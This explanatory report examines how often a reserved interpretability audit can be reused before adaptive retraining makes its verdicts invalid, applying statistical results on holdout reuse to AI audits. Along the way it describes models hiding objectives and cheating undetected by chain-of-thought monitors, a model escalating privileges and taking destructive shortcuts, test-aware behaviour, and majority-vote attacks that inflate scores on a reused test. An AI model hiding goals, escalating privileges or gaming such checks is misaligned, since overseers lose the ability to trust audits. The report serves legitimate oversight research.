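# How often a reserved interpretability audit can be reused before its verdicts stop being valid

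## What is a reserved interpretability audit, and what does it mean to reuse one?

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal computations as well as its visible answers. Developers run such audits to look for problems that ordinary testing can miss, such as a goal that a model acts on but denies having. An audit is *reserved* if the developer keeps it out of training and development and runs it only on finished models. A finished model submitted to the audit is a *candidate*. A *consultation* is one run of the audit on one candidate, with some result reported to the developer.

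Reuse becomes a problem when a candidate model fails, because the developer will usually change something, retrain and submit a new candidate to the same audit. The new candidate then depends on the earlier verdict. The usual statistical guarantees assume that nobody used the test data to choose the model, and that assumption is false from the second use of the audit onward. Adaptive data analysis, a branch of statistics and computer science, has a developed theory of how much a data set can safely be reused. No published work appears to set a corresponding limit for interpretability audits.

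### What an audit reads

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next piece of text. Interpretability methods try to establish what the activations represent. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as honest answers and lies, and then use to score new activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) likens these features to "virtual neurons". Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. In *steering*, researchers strengthen or suppress a pattern in the activations while the model runs and observe whether its behaviour changes.

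The same Anthropic exercise shows why auditors want both kinds of method. Researchers had trained a model to chase high scores from reward models, the AI judges that grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because its training documents described reward models as favouring it. Features connected with reward-model errors were active while the model wrote such a recipe, but this showed only a correlation. By switching the features on and off, the researchers could establish that they were a cause of the model's adding chocolate. Steering can also help when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes audits run while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

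An audit combines several of these tools and ends in a judgement. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) automated the process with an AI agent that could chat with the model under investigation and use a configurable set of tools, including steering and sparse autoencoder features. The agent kept a log, listed the hidden behaviours it suspected and finally cut the list to at most ten. A classifier then checked whether any of them matched the behaviour the researchers had planted. An audit of a real candidate has no planted answer to check against, so somebody has to decide whether the findings amount to a problem. The *report* is whatever the developer then learns, from a single pass/fail bit to a full written account.

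These verdicts can support claims about a model's safety. For example, Anthropic has cited its pre-deployment alignment audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company from within.

### Why a developer keeps an audit in reserve

Machine learning has long used a similar arrangement, the *holdout* set. A model may do well on its training data only because it has memorised them, so practitioners split their data at random, train on one part and estimate accuracy on the other. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that this estimate is valid when the predictor is independent of the holdout. They add that in practice people rarely use a holdout only once.

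Besides memorising test items, a model can learn to hide a problem from an interpretability audit. The audit's *detector* is the method that turns internal activity into a flag or a score. If a developer rewards a model during training for low detector scores, the model can earn that reward by losing the problem or by keeping it in a form that the detector misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him and describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a model on coding tasks while penalising signs of cheating in its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in that reasoning. The experiment tested written reasoning,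 so it applies to activations only by analogy.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also quotes, notes that all alignment training puts pressure on some stand-in for the behaviour people want. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on measures of outputs but forbid it on measures of internals, and thinks the answer depends on empirical facts that nobody has yet established. The essay itself supports training on some such measures, but accepts that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it stays out of training. So even a developer who agrees with Nanda needs to decide which measures to reserve for evaluation.

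Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one reserved audit in practice. Anthropic treats its outer layer of oversight, which includes auditing, as a "test set", and does not train on it or tune fixes against it. When that layer reveals an issue, staff build a small fixed evaluation that recreates the issue and test fixes on that evaluation. The training data for the fix come from a third source. Anthropic also reports that it does not train against monitors that read activations. It lists two exceptions, both involving written reasoning: some filtered transcripts from earlier models, and a bug that let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes.

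### The retrain-and-audit loop

With an audit in reserve, development runs like this:

1. The developer trains a candidate, using any data and any tests except the reserved audit.
2. An auditor, who may work for the same company, runs the reserved audit on the finished candidate.
3. The auditor gives the developer a report.
4. If the candidate passes, the developer stops and keeps that model.
5. If it fails, the developer changes the training (removes a data set, repairs a faulty reward, adds new exercises), produces another candidate and goes back to step 2.

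The training algorithm never uses a reserved audit's test cases as training data or its scores as reward. The audit still influences training, because people read the report and decide what to change. Anthropic acknowledges that findings from its held-out layer inform training indirectly. It also warns that iterating frequently against an evaluation can have an effect similar to training on it directly, if the changes have many degrees of freedom.

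Mythos Preview is a real example of a model changed because of what its developer observed, although the observations came from trial use inside the company and not from an audit. After seeing the model escalate its own privileges and take destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training environments that penalise such behaviour. It deliberately made these environments unlike its evaluations and built them without iterating against any evaluation. These sensible precautions limit how much detail can leak from test to training, but the decision to retrain still depended on what staff had seen.

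A choice that depends on earlier reports from the same data is *adaptive*. Suppose candidate A fails, so the developer drops a batch of role-play dialogues to produce candidate B. With a different draw of test cases, A might have passed, and the developer would never have made B. The *transcript* is the sequence of all reports so far. After three consultations, it might be "fail, fail, pass". If the auditor also gives scores, it might be "fail at 14%, fail at 11%, pass at 9.5%", which gives the developer more information to guide the next change.

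Dwork and colleagues built an artificial case to show how badly adaptive choices can distort a measurement. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each record and assigned the labels by coin flip, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that correlated most strongly with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation in the holdout had the same sign and exceeded a minimum size, and combined them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on that same holdout was above 63%. This shows that a holdout can give an inflated result even when nobody trains on it in the ordinary sense. The 13-point gap doesn't predict how large the error would be in an audit, because the analyst checked hundreds of attributes against the holdout, which reveals far more than a handful of pass/fail verdicts would.

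### A running example

It helps to have one set of numbers to carry through the argument. They are an illustration and come from no actual audit.

An auditor has 2,000 *audit items*, each a prompt or scenario, drawn independently from one source. The auditor runs one detector, such as a probe for deception, on a candidate's activations for every item. The share of items the detector flags is the *flag rate*. A candidate passes if its flag rate is at most 10%, or 200 items. The auditor sets this threshold before the first consultation and never changes it.

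A candidate with 190 flags has a measured rate of 9.5%. If the auditor kept drawing fresh items from the same source indefinitely, the rate would settle at some value, perhaps 10.4%. This long-run rate is the *population value*, and the measured rate is an estimate of it.

The auditor tolerates an error of 5 percentage points and accepts a total error probability of 5%. The verdicts are *valid* if, with 95% probability, no audited candidate has a population flag rate more than 5 points above its measured one. This probability is over the random draw of the 2,000 items and covers all consultations together. The requirement limits only underestimates, because a measured rate that is too high may lead to a needless round of training but doesn't make a candidate look better than it is.

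For a candidate that nobody chose with the items in view, this is easy to satisfy. Dwork and colleagues work with averages of any function $\phi$ that takes values between 0 and 1. To apply that to an audit, let $\phi(x)=1$ if the detector flags the candidate on item $x$, and $\phi(x)=0$ otherwise. The measured flag rate is then the average of $\phi$ over the $n$ items, and the population value is its expected value on a fresh item. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, says that the chance of the measured rate falling short of the population value by more than $\tau$ is at most

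$$e^{-2\tau^2 n}.$$

With $\tau=0.05$ and $n=2{,}000$, the exponent is $-10$ and the bound is about 0.000045, or one in 22,000. A single such candidate uses up less than a thousandth of the 5% the auditor has allowed. The application to audits and the arithmetic are not in Dwork and colleagues' paper.

In this sense, a valid verdict on the candidate that passed at 9.5% means only that the population value is no higher than 14.5%. An auditor who needs the population value to stay under 10% would have to set the pass threshold at 5%.

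### How a pass can mislead

A *false pass* is a pass given to a model that has the problem the audit looks for. If the probe flagged the chocolate-loving model on only 150 items, the model would pass at 7.5% even though it was still optimizing for reward-model scores. A pass can mislead because of chance in a finite sample, selection among many candidates, or a detector that does not track the problem.

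A model can pass by chance if it does better on the 2,000 items than it would across the population. A candidate with a population value of 11% is over the threshold, but a binomial calculation shows that it would still pass on about 8% of random draws of items. The tolerance of 5 points allows a gap this small between measured and population values, because its purpose is to rule out large ones. Adaptive choices can widen the gap, because the developer may drift towards models that do well on these particular items and worse on fresh ones. This error is called *adaptive overfitting*, and adaptive data analysis addresses it with theorems that limit how far measured flag rates can be from population values.

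Selection would still be a problem even with unlimited items and perfectly measured flag rates. Suppose the detector misses one in ten of the models that have the flaw it tests for. If a developer's methods keep producing such models and the developer keeps submitting them, the detector will probably miss one eventually, and the developer will stop there.

The detector may also be measuring something other than what its users believe. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, one researcher needed only 90 minutes with sparse autoencoder features to find the training documents that revealed the model's hidden objective. But the team later found those documents equally well with an ordinary search for text similar in meaning to the researcher's prompt, so the features may simply have matched the topic rather than extracted knowledge that the model was concealing. This doubt does not apply to the recipe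 case, where such a search would find only more recipes but the features did point to reward models. If a detector does measure the wrong thing, testing it on a larger sample, even two million items, would make its flag rate more precise without fixing the problem.

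## Why do error bounds fail when later models depend on earlier verdicts?

In the running example, the error bound of one in 22,000 covers a single candidate chosen without knowledge of the audit items. The bound extends easily to many candidates if the developer names them all before the auditor draws the items, but not in the same way if the developer chooses each new candidate in response to the last report. The difference comes from one step in a short proof.

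### Candidates named in advance

Suppose the developer has $k$ finished candidates before the auditor draws any items. Let $A_t$ be the event that the measured flag rate of candidate $t$ falls more than $\tau$ below its population value. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each such error to $e^{-2\tau^2 n}$. The probability that at least one of them happens can't be larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule that statisticians call the *union bound*. Together these give

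$$P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_k)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{k}P(A_t)\;\le\;k\,e^{-2\tau^2 n}.$$

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on scoring machine-learning competitions, states the same result with an extra factor of 2 because it counts overestimates as well as underestimates.

The union bound holds even if the errors tend to occur together, so the candidates can be near-copies of one another. In the running example, the auditor's total error allowance of 5% leaves room for 1,101 candidates. The developer may even pick the lowest scorer afterwards, since the guarantee covers all of them at once. (This figure, like the others below for the running example, is a calculation made here and comes from no paper.)

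If $\beta$ is the total error probability the auditor accepts, the number of items needed is

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{2\tau^2}.$$

Because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, auditing ten times as many candidates requires only about 460 more items. Doubling the audit to 4,000 items would raise the permitted number of candidates to about 24 million.

### The step that fails

Now suppose the developer chooses candidate $t$ after reading the reports on the earlier candidates. The first inequality in the display still holds, because the union bound applies to any events. The second no longer follows, because it replaces each $P(A_t)$ with $e^{-2\tau^2 n}$, and that bound is no longer justified.

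Hoeffding's inequality applies when the choice of function $\phi_t$ does not depend on which items the auditor draws. The flags $\phi_t(x_1),\dots,\phi_t(x_n)$ are then independent draws whose mean is the population value. In the retrain-and-audit loop, the developer picks $\phi_t$ using earlier reports on the same items, so $\phi_t$ depends on those items and its flags on them need not behave like fresh draws. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in general terms. An analysis may come with a guarantee for every fixed list of earlier results, but the analyst runs it on results that depend on the data.

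If the report named every item the detector had flagged, the developer could train the next candidate to avoid flags on those prompts. The measured rate might then fall to zero with no improvement on fresh items. A single pass/fail bit reveals far less, and counting the transcripts a developer could have received gives a bound on the damage. But keeping the items secret doesn't restore the original bound. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that later models still depend on earlier results even if the test set is hidden and none of its examples have leaked into training.

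### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt devised an attack that shows how large the error can get. For example, a test might have 2,000 yes/no items with hidden answers, and an entrant who submits a list of answers learns how many are right. The entrant knows nothing about the subject and fills in 200 lists by coin flip. In Blum and Hardt's version, the entrant discards the lists that scored below half, then answers each item by a majority vote of the rest. A slightly stronger version reverses every answer in the low-scoring lists instead of discarding them, so all 200 lists count in the vote.

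By chance, a random list typically lands about 18 items above or below 1,000 correct answers. After the inversions, every list is on the right side of half, and an average one has about 1,018 correct answers, or 50.9%. That edge is tiny, but a majority vote over many lists amplifies it. With $k$ lists and $n$ items, the expected score of the vote is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

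where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 200 lists and 2,000 items this comes to 60%. (Discarding the bad lists instead gives about 57%.) On fresh items the vote is still a coin flip, so its true accuracy is 50%.

Picking the best of the 200 fixed lists would raise the score only to about 53%. The other seven points come from the 201st list, the only one that depends on earlier reports. If the entrant had fixed all 201 lists in advance, the union bound would put the chance of overestimating any of them by 10 points below one in a quadrillion. Using earlier reports, an entrant would need only about 50 lists to produce a 5-point gap, far fewer than the 1,101 that the formula for fixed candidates seems to allow.

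Blum and Hardt prove that their attack opens a gap of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ with probability at least two thirds, whereas the error for a fixed set of candidates grows like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. They also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score, and the attacker didn't need to know which. The resulting submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 labels but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

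The proof assumes that each reported score is accurate to about $1/\sqrt n$, or 2.2 points on 2,000 items. The competition platform Kaggle reported scores much more precisely than that. But the attack only uses whether each list scored above or below 50%, so a pass/fail report with a 50% threshold would work just as well. Reporting only pass or fail is therefore not a complete defence if the developer can ask often enough.

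Allouah and Duchi extended the idea from lists of labels to language models. Their attacker submitted random *routers*, each of which sends every prompt to one of two existing models, and then combined them by majority vote. Even when the attacker saw only a single overall score, and only when it set a new record, gaps opened between scores on the reused test and scores on held-out data. Across four benchmarks, the 90th percentile of the largest gap ranged from 2.0 to 7.2 points. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, which is practical for routers but impractical for models that have to be retrained.

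### A well-meaning version

This can happen to a well-meaning analyst whose method looks sensible. An appendix to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an analyst who has $n$ records with $d$ attributes and wants a linear model with a high average score. She checks whether each attribute is positive or negative on average, then gives them all equal weights with matching signs. If the attributes are pure noise, every such model has a true score of zero, but her model's measured score on the same records averages $\sqrt{2d/(\pi n)}$. This is the same expression as in the majority vote, with attributes in place of random lists.

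Something similar could happen in the running example. Say the 2,000 audit items cover 40 topics with 50 items each, and the current candidate has a population flag rate of 12% on every topic. The team tries 40 small training changes, one for each topic. Each change alters which of the topic's items the detector flags but leaves the topic's population rate at 12%, so none of the changes truly helps. After each change, the team consults the audit, keeps the change if the total number of flags has fallen, and otherwise reverts it.

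For each topic, the team gets the lower of two random counts, which averages about 1.3 flags below the expected six. Over 40 topics, that removes roughly 52 flags and lowers the measured rate from 12% to 9.4%, so the candidate will usually pass. A model with the same population rate that had not been selected this way would pass on only about 0.3% of draws. The 2.6-point gap is still within the 5-point tolerance, but it grows with the square root of the number of changes and would reach 5 points with around 160 changes on correspondingly narrower topics.

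This calculation makes two assumptions that exaggerate the problem. It assumes that each change redraws all the flags in its topic, when a real change would probably leave most of them as they were. It also assumes that the team sees exact flag counts, because it has to notice differences of one or two items in 2,000. Some changes would be real improvements worth keeping, but the team couldn't tell which ones from the scores alone. The usual methods of re-splitting the data wouldn't help either. Dwork and colleagues note that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap fixes the overfitting in their coin-flip experiment.

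### Limits on any method of reporting

Two papers show that there is a limit to what an auditor can achieve by any method more sophisticated than reporting the raw flag rate. They study *statistical queries*, which are requests for the average of some function over a whole population. In an audit, each candidate's flag rate is one query, and the auditor must use $n$ random items to give answers that are accurate for the population.

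*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer somewhat more than $n^3$ adaptive queries from $n$ samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to the order of $n^2$. Both results assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as does nearly all cryptography.

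Both proofs construct an analyst who works out which items the auditor holds. They borrow a tool for catching film pirates, the *fingerprinting code*, which gives each customer's copy its own pattern of hidden marks. Even if several customers blend their copies, the pattern in the pirated version still gives at least one of them away. In the proofs, the items in the auditor's sample play the pirates:

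1. The analyst sets up a population of $2{,}000n$ possible items, each with its own secret key. She knows all of them, but not which $n$ the auditor has drawn.
2. Each query assigns a mark to every possible item and encrypts it, so that an efficient auditor can read only the marks on items in its sample.
3. Accurate answers have to agree with those marks, and after enough queries they expose an item in the sample.
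4. The analyst sets the exposed item to zero in all later queries, which shrinks the sample that the auditor can effectively use, and goes on.
5. Once she has exposed nearly the whole sample, she can ask a question on which it misrepresents the population.

Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about $n^2$ queries to expose each item and has to repeat this nearly $n$ times. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code, which adjusts as it identifies items and exposes the whole sample in about $n^2$ queries. They also prove a version of the result that uses no cryptography and holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power, provided that each item takes on the order of $n^2$ bits to describe.

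The quadratic limit is close to the best possible, because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that handles roughly $n^2$ adaptive queries by adding noise to the answers. For 2,000 items, $n^2$ is four million, but the theorems leave out constant factors, so they don't guarantee that four million queries are safe. The $n^2$ figure also doesn't apply to an auditor who reports flag rates without added noise. Those rates can be badly wrong after a number of queries proportional to $n$, as the majority vote shows.

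### How many items each case needs

The table compares the audit sizes required in the running example, with a tolerance of 5 points and a total error probability of 5%. Drawing a fresh set of items for each candidate is the safe option, because the ordinary proof then applies every time. The last column gives the audit size at which the majority vote produces an average gap of 5 points, if all but the final submission are random guesses. The gap would be wider with a smaller audit, while a larger audit would withstand this attack but not necessarily others.

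| Candidates | Items if all are named in advance | Items if each gets a fresh set | Items at which the majority vote gains 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 10,600 | about 400 |
| 100 | 1,521 | 152,100 | about 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,981 | 1,981,000 | about 40,000 |

For a fixed tolerance, the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of $k$ if the developer names the candidates in advance. It grows in proportion to $k$ if later candidates depend on earlier verdicts and the auditor reports plain averages. The noise method of Dwork and colleagues reduces this to roughly $\sqrt k$.

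Adaptive queries can also require more records for the same precision. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) gives a lower bound for methods whose answers must be accurate on both the sample and the population. The required number of records in this bound grows with $1/\tau^3$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. For fixed queries, it grows with $1/\tau^2$. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the requirement by eight for adaptive queries and by four for fixed ones.

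### Why ordinary development may be far from the worst case

*On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) explains that theorists assume a hostile analyst because a method that withstands someone trying to break it will withstand every other analyst too. The drawback is that an impossibility proof needs only one analyst who succeeds, and that analyst may behave nothing like a developer.

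In Steinke and Ullman's proofs, the analyst designs the population and plants secret keys in it. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) argues that this assumption is too strong for most applications, because a researcher testing hypotheses usually knows no more about the population than the party holding the data. The paper finds that accurate answers still become computationally hard to give when the analyst lacks this advantage, though the result requires stronger cryptographic assumptions.

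A developer also has less control over the queries than the hostile analyst, who chooses the value of her query on every possible item. The developer can change a data set or a reward, but has to accept whatever pattern of flags the new model produces. Each attempt also requires a training run, so four million consultations are impractical, and even the 50 needed for a 5-point gap would be a lot for a large model. It would also be difficult to make 50 candidates whose flags vary like coin flips.

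One condition of the lower bounds is that the population has far more possible items than the auditor holds, because results on a sample that covers nearly everything can't differ much from results on the whole population. This condition does carry over to interpretability audits, since prompts and scenarios written in ordinary language easily meet it.

When the proof fails, the old error bound is no longer guaranteed, but a particular developer's flag rates may still be close to their population values. Experience with heavily reused public benchmarks is mostly reassuring. However, Allouah and Duchi consider it an open question how often ordinary model development runs into the weakness their attack exploits.

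## How many consultations does each kind of report allow?

When a developer chooses candidates in response to earlier reports, the candidates depend on the audit items, but only through those reports. If the reports can take only a few forms, only a limited number of different candidates could ever reach the auditor. The union bound can then cover all of them, including those the developer never builds.

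### The description-length theorem

Dwork and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about description length, the number of bits needed to write down what an analyst has learned from the data. Let $S$ be the auditor's random sample of items, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of transcripts the developer might have received before submitting a particular candidate, and $A(S)$ the transcript the sample produces. After receiving a transcript $y$, the developer would build some candidate. Let $R(y)$ be the set of samples that would give a misleading result for that candidate. In the running example, a result is misleading if the measured flag rate is more than 5 points below the population value.

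The theorem says that if $P(S\in R(y))\le q$ for every fixed transcript $y$, then

$$P\big(S\in R(A(S))\big)\;\le\;|\mathcal{Y}|\,q,$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible transcripts.

The proof takes a few lines. If the actual result is misleading, then $S$ lies in $R(y)$ for the transcript $y$ that occurred. That transcript is a member of $\mathcal{Y}$, so $S$ lies in at least one of the sets $R(y)$. By the union bound,

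$$P\big(S\in R(A(S))\big)\;\le\;\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}P(S\in R(y))\;\le\;|\mathcal{Y}|\,q.$$

This works because each $y$ in the sum is a fixed string of reports. A developer who hears "fail, fail" would train the same model whichever items the auditor drew, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to that model, and $q=e^{-2\tau^2n}$.

Real training also involves random seeds, and a developer's choices may depend on other tests or a colleague's suggestion. Dwork and colleagues deal with randomness by fixing every random choice first, applying the theorem, and then averaging over the choices. The same argument covers any influence that is independent of the audit items, so developers don't have to know in advance what they would do after each transcript. (Hoeffding's inequality does assume that the items are independent draws, which may not be true of a real collection of prompts.)

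To apply the theorem to a whole series of consultations, let $N$ be the number of different candidates that could come before the auditor, counting every consultation and every possible transcript. In the running example, the verdicts are valid if $N e^{-10}\le 0.05$, or

$$N\;\le\;0.05\,e^{10}\;\approx\;1{,}101.$$

This is the same number as for candidates named in advance, but $N$ now includes hypothetical candidates. How quickly consultations use it up depends on what the auditor reports. The application to audits and all the counts for the running example are this report's own calculations.

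### Stopping at the first pass

Suppose the auditor reports only pass or fail and retires all 2,000 items as soon as a candidate passes. The developer then submits candidate $t$ only if all earlier candidates failed, so the transcript at that point must consist of $t-1$ failures. Only one such transcript exists, so only one candidate could be in position $t$.

Before the auditor draws any items, the developer could in principle write out the whole plan of submitting A, then B if A fails, then C if B fails. The items determine only how far through the plan the developer gets. Therefore $k$ consultations involve $k$ possible candidates, and the limit is 1,101 consultations.

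Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, derived this result for a system that tests each new version of a model and tells the developer whether it passed. They acknowledge that it may seem counter-intuitive that a developer who gets feedback needs no more test data than one who gets none. The drawback is that the team needs new items as soon as a candidate passes, even if that is the third candidate and the team had planned for hundreds of consultations.

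The rule also blocks the majority-vote attack, in which the entrant learns from a mixture of passes and failures. If an entrant submits random lists, each with a 50% chance of passing, and has to stop at the first pass, the chance that the first 10 all fail is about one in a thousand. The entrant could learn from a long run of failures by reversing every failed list, but longer runs, which reveal more, are less likely.

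The auditor can make the report that accompanies the pass as long and detailed as necessary, because no later candidate depends on it. Later candidates can depend on the failure reports. If the auditor adds "close" or "not close" to each failure report, there are $2^{t-1}$ possible transcripts before candidate $t$ instead of one, which reduces the limit from 1,101 consultations to 10.

### Continuing after a pass

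A developer may want to keep using the same audit after a pass, for example to check the next version of the model. Passes and failures can then come in any order, so the number of possible candidates over $k$ consultations is

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{k-1}\;=\;2^k-1.$$

Ten consultations involve 1,023 possible candidates and eleven involve 2,047, so the limit is 10. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) study how makers of medical software could update their models without collecting new test data each time. They describe the possible models as a branching tree. The developer follows one path and never sees the models on the other branches, but the error bound has to cover them all.

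This exponential growth has a limited effect on the number of items required, which depends only on its logarithm. In an example from Renggli and colleagues with a 5-point tolerance and an error probability of one in 10,000, 32 evaluations need 6,279 test examples with pass/fail feedback and 2,536 without feedback. Using a fresh set for each evaluation would take 32 times 2,536 examples, or about 81,000. With a one-point tolerance, pass/fail feedback requires about 157,000 examples, which Renggli and colleagues consider less practical. In the running example, each extra bit in the transcript requires $\ln 2/(2\tau^2)$, or about 139, more items.

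Between stopping at the first pass and never stopping, an auditor can retire the items after a set number of passes. This rule is the equivalent of SparseValidate, an algorithm that Dwork and colleagues analysed, which answers yes/no questions about a holdout until it has given a set number of yeses. If the auditor retires the items at the second pass, the transcript before candidate $t$ contains either no passes or one pass in any of $t-1$ positions, which makes $t$ possibilities. The total over $k$ consultations is $k(k+1)/2$, so the limit is 46 consultations. Retiring the items at the third pass allows 18, and at the fourth, 13.

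### Scores and written reports

A flag rate rounded to a whole percentage point can take 101 values. Two consultations involve $1+101=102$ possible candidates, and three involve $1+101+101^2=10{,}303$, so the limit is 2. Stopping at the first pass doesn't raise this limit, because a failing score can take about 90 values. An exact count of flagged items can take 2,001 values, so its limit is 1. Counting candidates this way does not apply to methods that add random noise to scores, which rely on a different argument.

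For a written report, the second candidate is covered only if the first report could have taken at most 1,100 forms. That is slightly more than 10 bits of information, and a single word from an ordinary English vocabulary can convey more. A long written report therefore allows only one valid consultation, the one it describes. If the report is 300 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write) and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, covering every possible report of that length would require about 650,000 audit items.

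Reporting only a verdict is a serious drawback for interpretability audits, because much of their value is in the written findings. If the auditor says only "fail", the developer doesn't know which prompts set off the detector or what the model's activations seemed to represent. One solution is to use different items for diagnosis and for verdicts. Dwork and colleagues suggest something similar for holdouts, where a separate data set can supply corrected estimates when a result fails validation.

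In the running example, the auditor could set aside 200 of the 2,000 items for diagnosis and tell the developer everything about them. The other 1,800 would still allow $0.05\,e^{9}\approx405$ consultations if the auditor reported only the verdict each time and stopped at the first pass. The remaining risk is that training on the 200 disclosed items teaches the model to evade the detector on the reserved items too.

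### Fresh items for each candidate

The auditor can avoid counting transcripts by splitting the items into separate sets and using each set once. The developer may then read everything about one set before building the next candidate, because that candidate will be tested on an independent set. But splitting the items makes each set smaller, so each measurement is less precise.

With two sets of 1,000, the chance of a misleading result is at most $e^{-5}$, or 0.67%, for each candidate and 1.3% across the two. With three sets of about 667, the upper bound is about 3.6% for each and more than 10% in total, which exceeds the 5% allowance. Splitting therefore allows 2 consultations. This is better than reusing the items if the developer gets a long written report, no better if the developer gets a rounded score, and much worse if the developer gets only pass or fail.

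The table gives the limits for the running example and for an audit twice its size.

| What the developer learns | Possible candidates in $k$ consultations | Limit with 2,000 items | Limit with 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, items retired at the first pass | $k$ | 1,101 | about 24 million |
| Pass/fail, items retired at the second pass | $k(k+1)/2$ | 46 | 6,964 |
| Pass/fail, continuing after passes | $2^k-1$ | 10 | 24 |
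| Score in whole percentage points | $(101^k-1)/100$ | 2 | 4 |
| Long written report | over the limit from $k=2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Anything, with a fresh set for each candidate | $k$, each on $1/k$ of the items | 2 | 4 |

Few developers could afford to retrain a large model even 46 times, so an auditor who gives only verdicts and retires the items after one or two passes is unlikely to reach the limit. If the auditor gives scores or written reports, one or two retrainings are enough to reach it.

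### What the limits assume

The limits hold only if the developer learns nothing about the audit items except through the reports the auditor has counted. The items must also stay out of the training data, where they could end up if, for example, the company logs a candidate's answers to audit prompts and later trains on those logs.

The auditor also has to choose the detector, the pass threshold and the retirement rule before drawing the items. If three candidates fail at about 11% and the auditor then decides that 12% is good enough, the data have influenced the rule, and the union bound has to include every rule the auditor might have adopted.

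Informal contact is harder to control. An auditor who tells a colleague that a candidate "nearly made it" has given an extra report. If the auditor helps design the next candidate, that candidate may depend on anything the auditor saw, so the official transcript of passes and failures no longer limits the number of possible candidates.

### Why the real limit may be higher

These limits come from a sufficient condition, so verdicts may still be valid when the limits are exceeded. For pass/fail reports that continue after passes, the majority-vote attack can open a 5-point gap with about 50 lists on a test with a 50% threshold, so the real limit there against the most hostile developer is between 10 and about 50.

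The counting method also has to allow for a developer who deliberately overfits to the hidden test set, and *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) names this requirement as the method's main limitation.

The union bound also adds up error probabilities as though the errors never overlapped, which makes it stricter than necessary when successive candidates are similar. Two versions of a model that share most of their training data will probably trigger the detector on many of the same items, so their measured rates will tend to be wrong together. Feng and colleagues developed methods that account for this. One compares the developer's models with those from an updating procedure that the developer specifies in advance, and it has more power when the two sets of models are more similar.

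When a test approves a model, their methods also pass that test's share of the error allowance to later tests. This is safe because a correct approval didn't need its share, and a wrong one means the error that the procedure guards against has already happened. In their experiments, these methods controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good modifications than the earlier methods.

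Renggli and colleagues also exploit similarity, by measuring the difference between the new model and the old one. If the two disagree on at most 10% of examples, this difference varies less by chance. For 32 evaluations with pass/fail feedback and a one-point tolerance, that reduces the number of examples needed from about 640,000 to 67,000. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a retrained candidate has improved on its predecessor, but not whether its flag rate is acceptable.

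A sharper inequality also allows more consultations. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for flag rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest, but a candidate that passes has a measured rate of at most 10%. Suppose the auditor only needs to prevent candidates with a population value above 15% from passing. A standard bound for yes/no data limits the chance that a fixed candidate of this kind passes to $e^{-21.8}$, instead of $e^{-10}$. The same tree of passes and failures then allows 27 consultations instead of 10. The guarantee is weaker, because a candidate with a measured rate of 5% could still have a population value of up to 15%.

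*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) shows that the worst-case error from reusing a test shrinks when each question has many possible answers. A detector that either flags an item or doesn't has only two possible answers, so an audit of it lacks this protection, which some ordinary benchmarks have.

### Can developers make progress with so little feedback?

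Bare verdicts are of little use unless people can improve a model with them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether AI research agents could do so on eight machine-learning data sets, which included census records, image classification, language modelling and reward modelling. Each agent was an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus that repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and asked for feedback from a hidden validation set. A separate holdout, which the agents never used, measured how well the models performed on fresh data.

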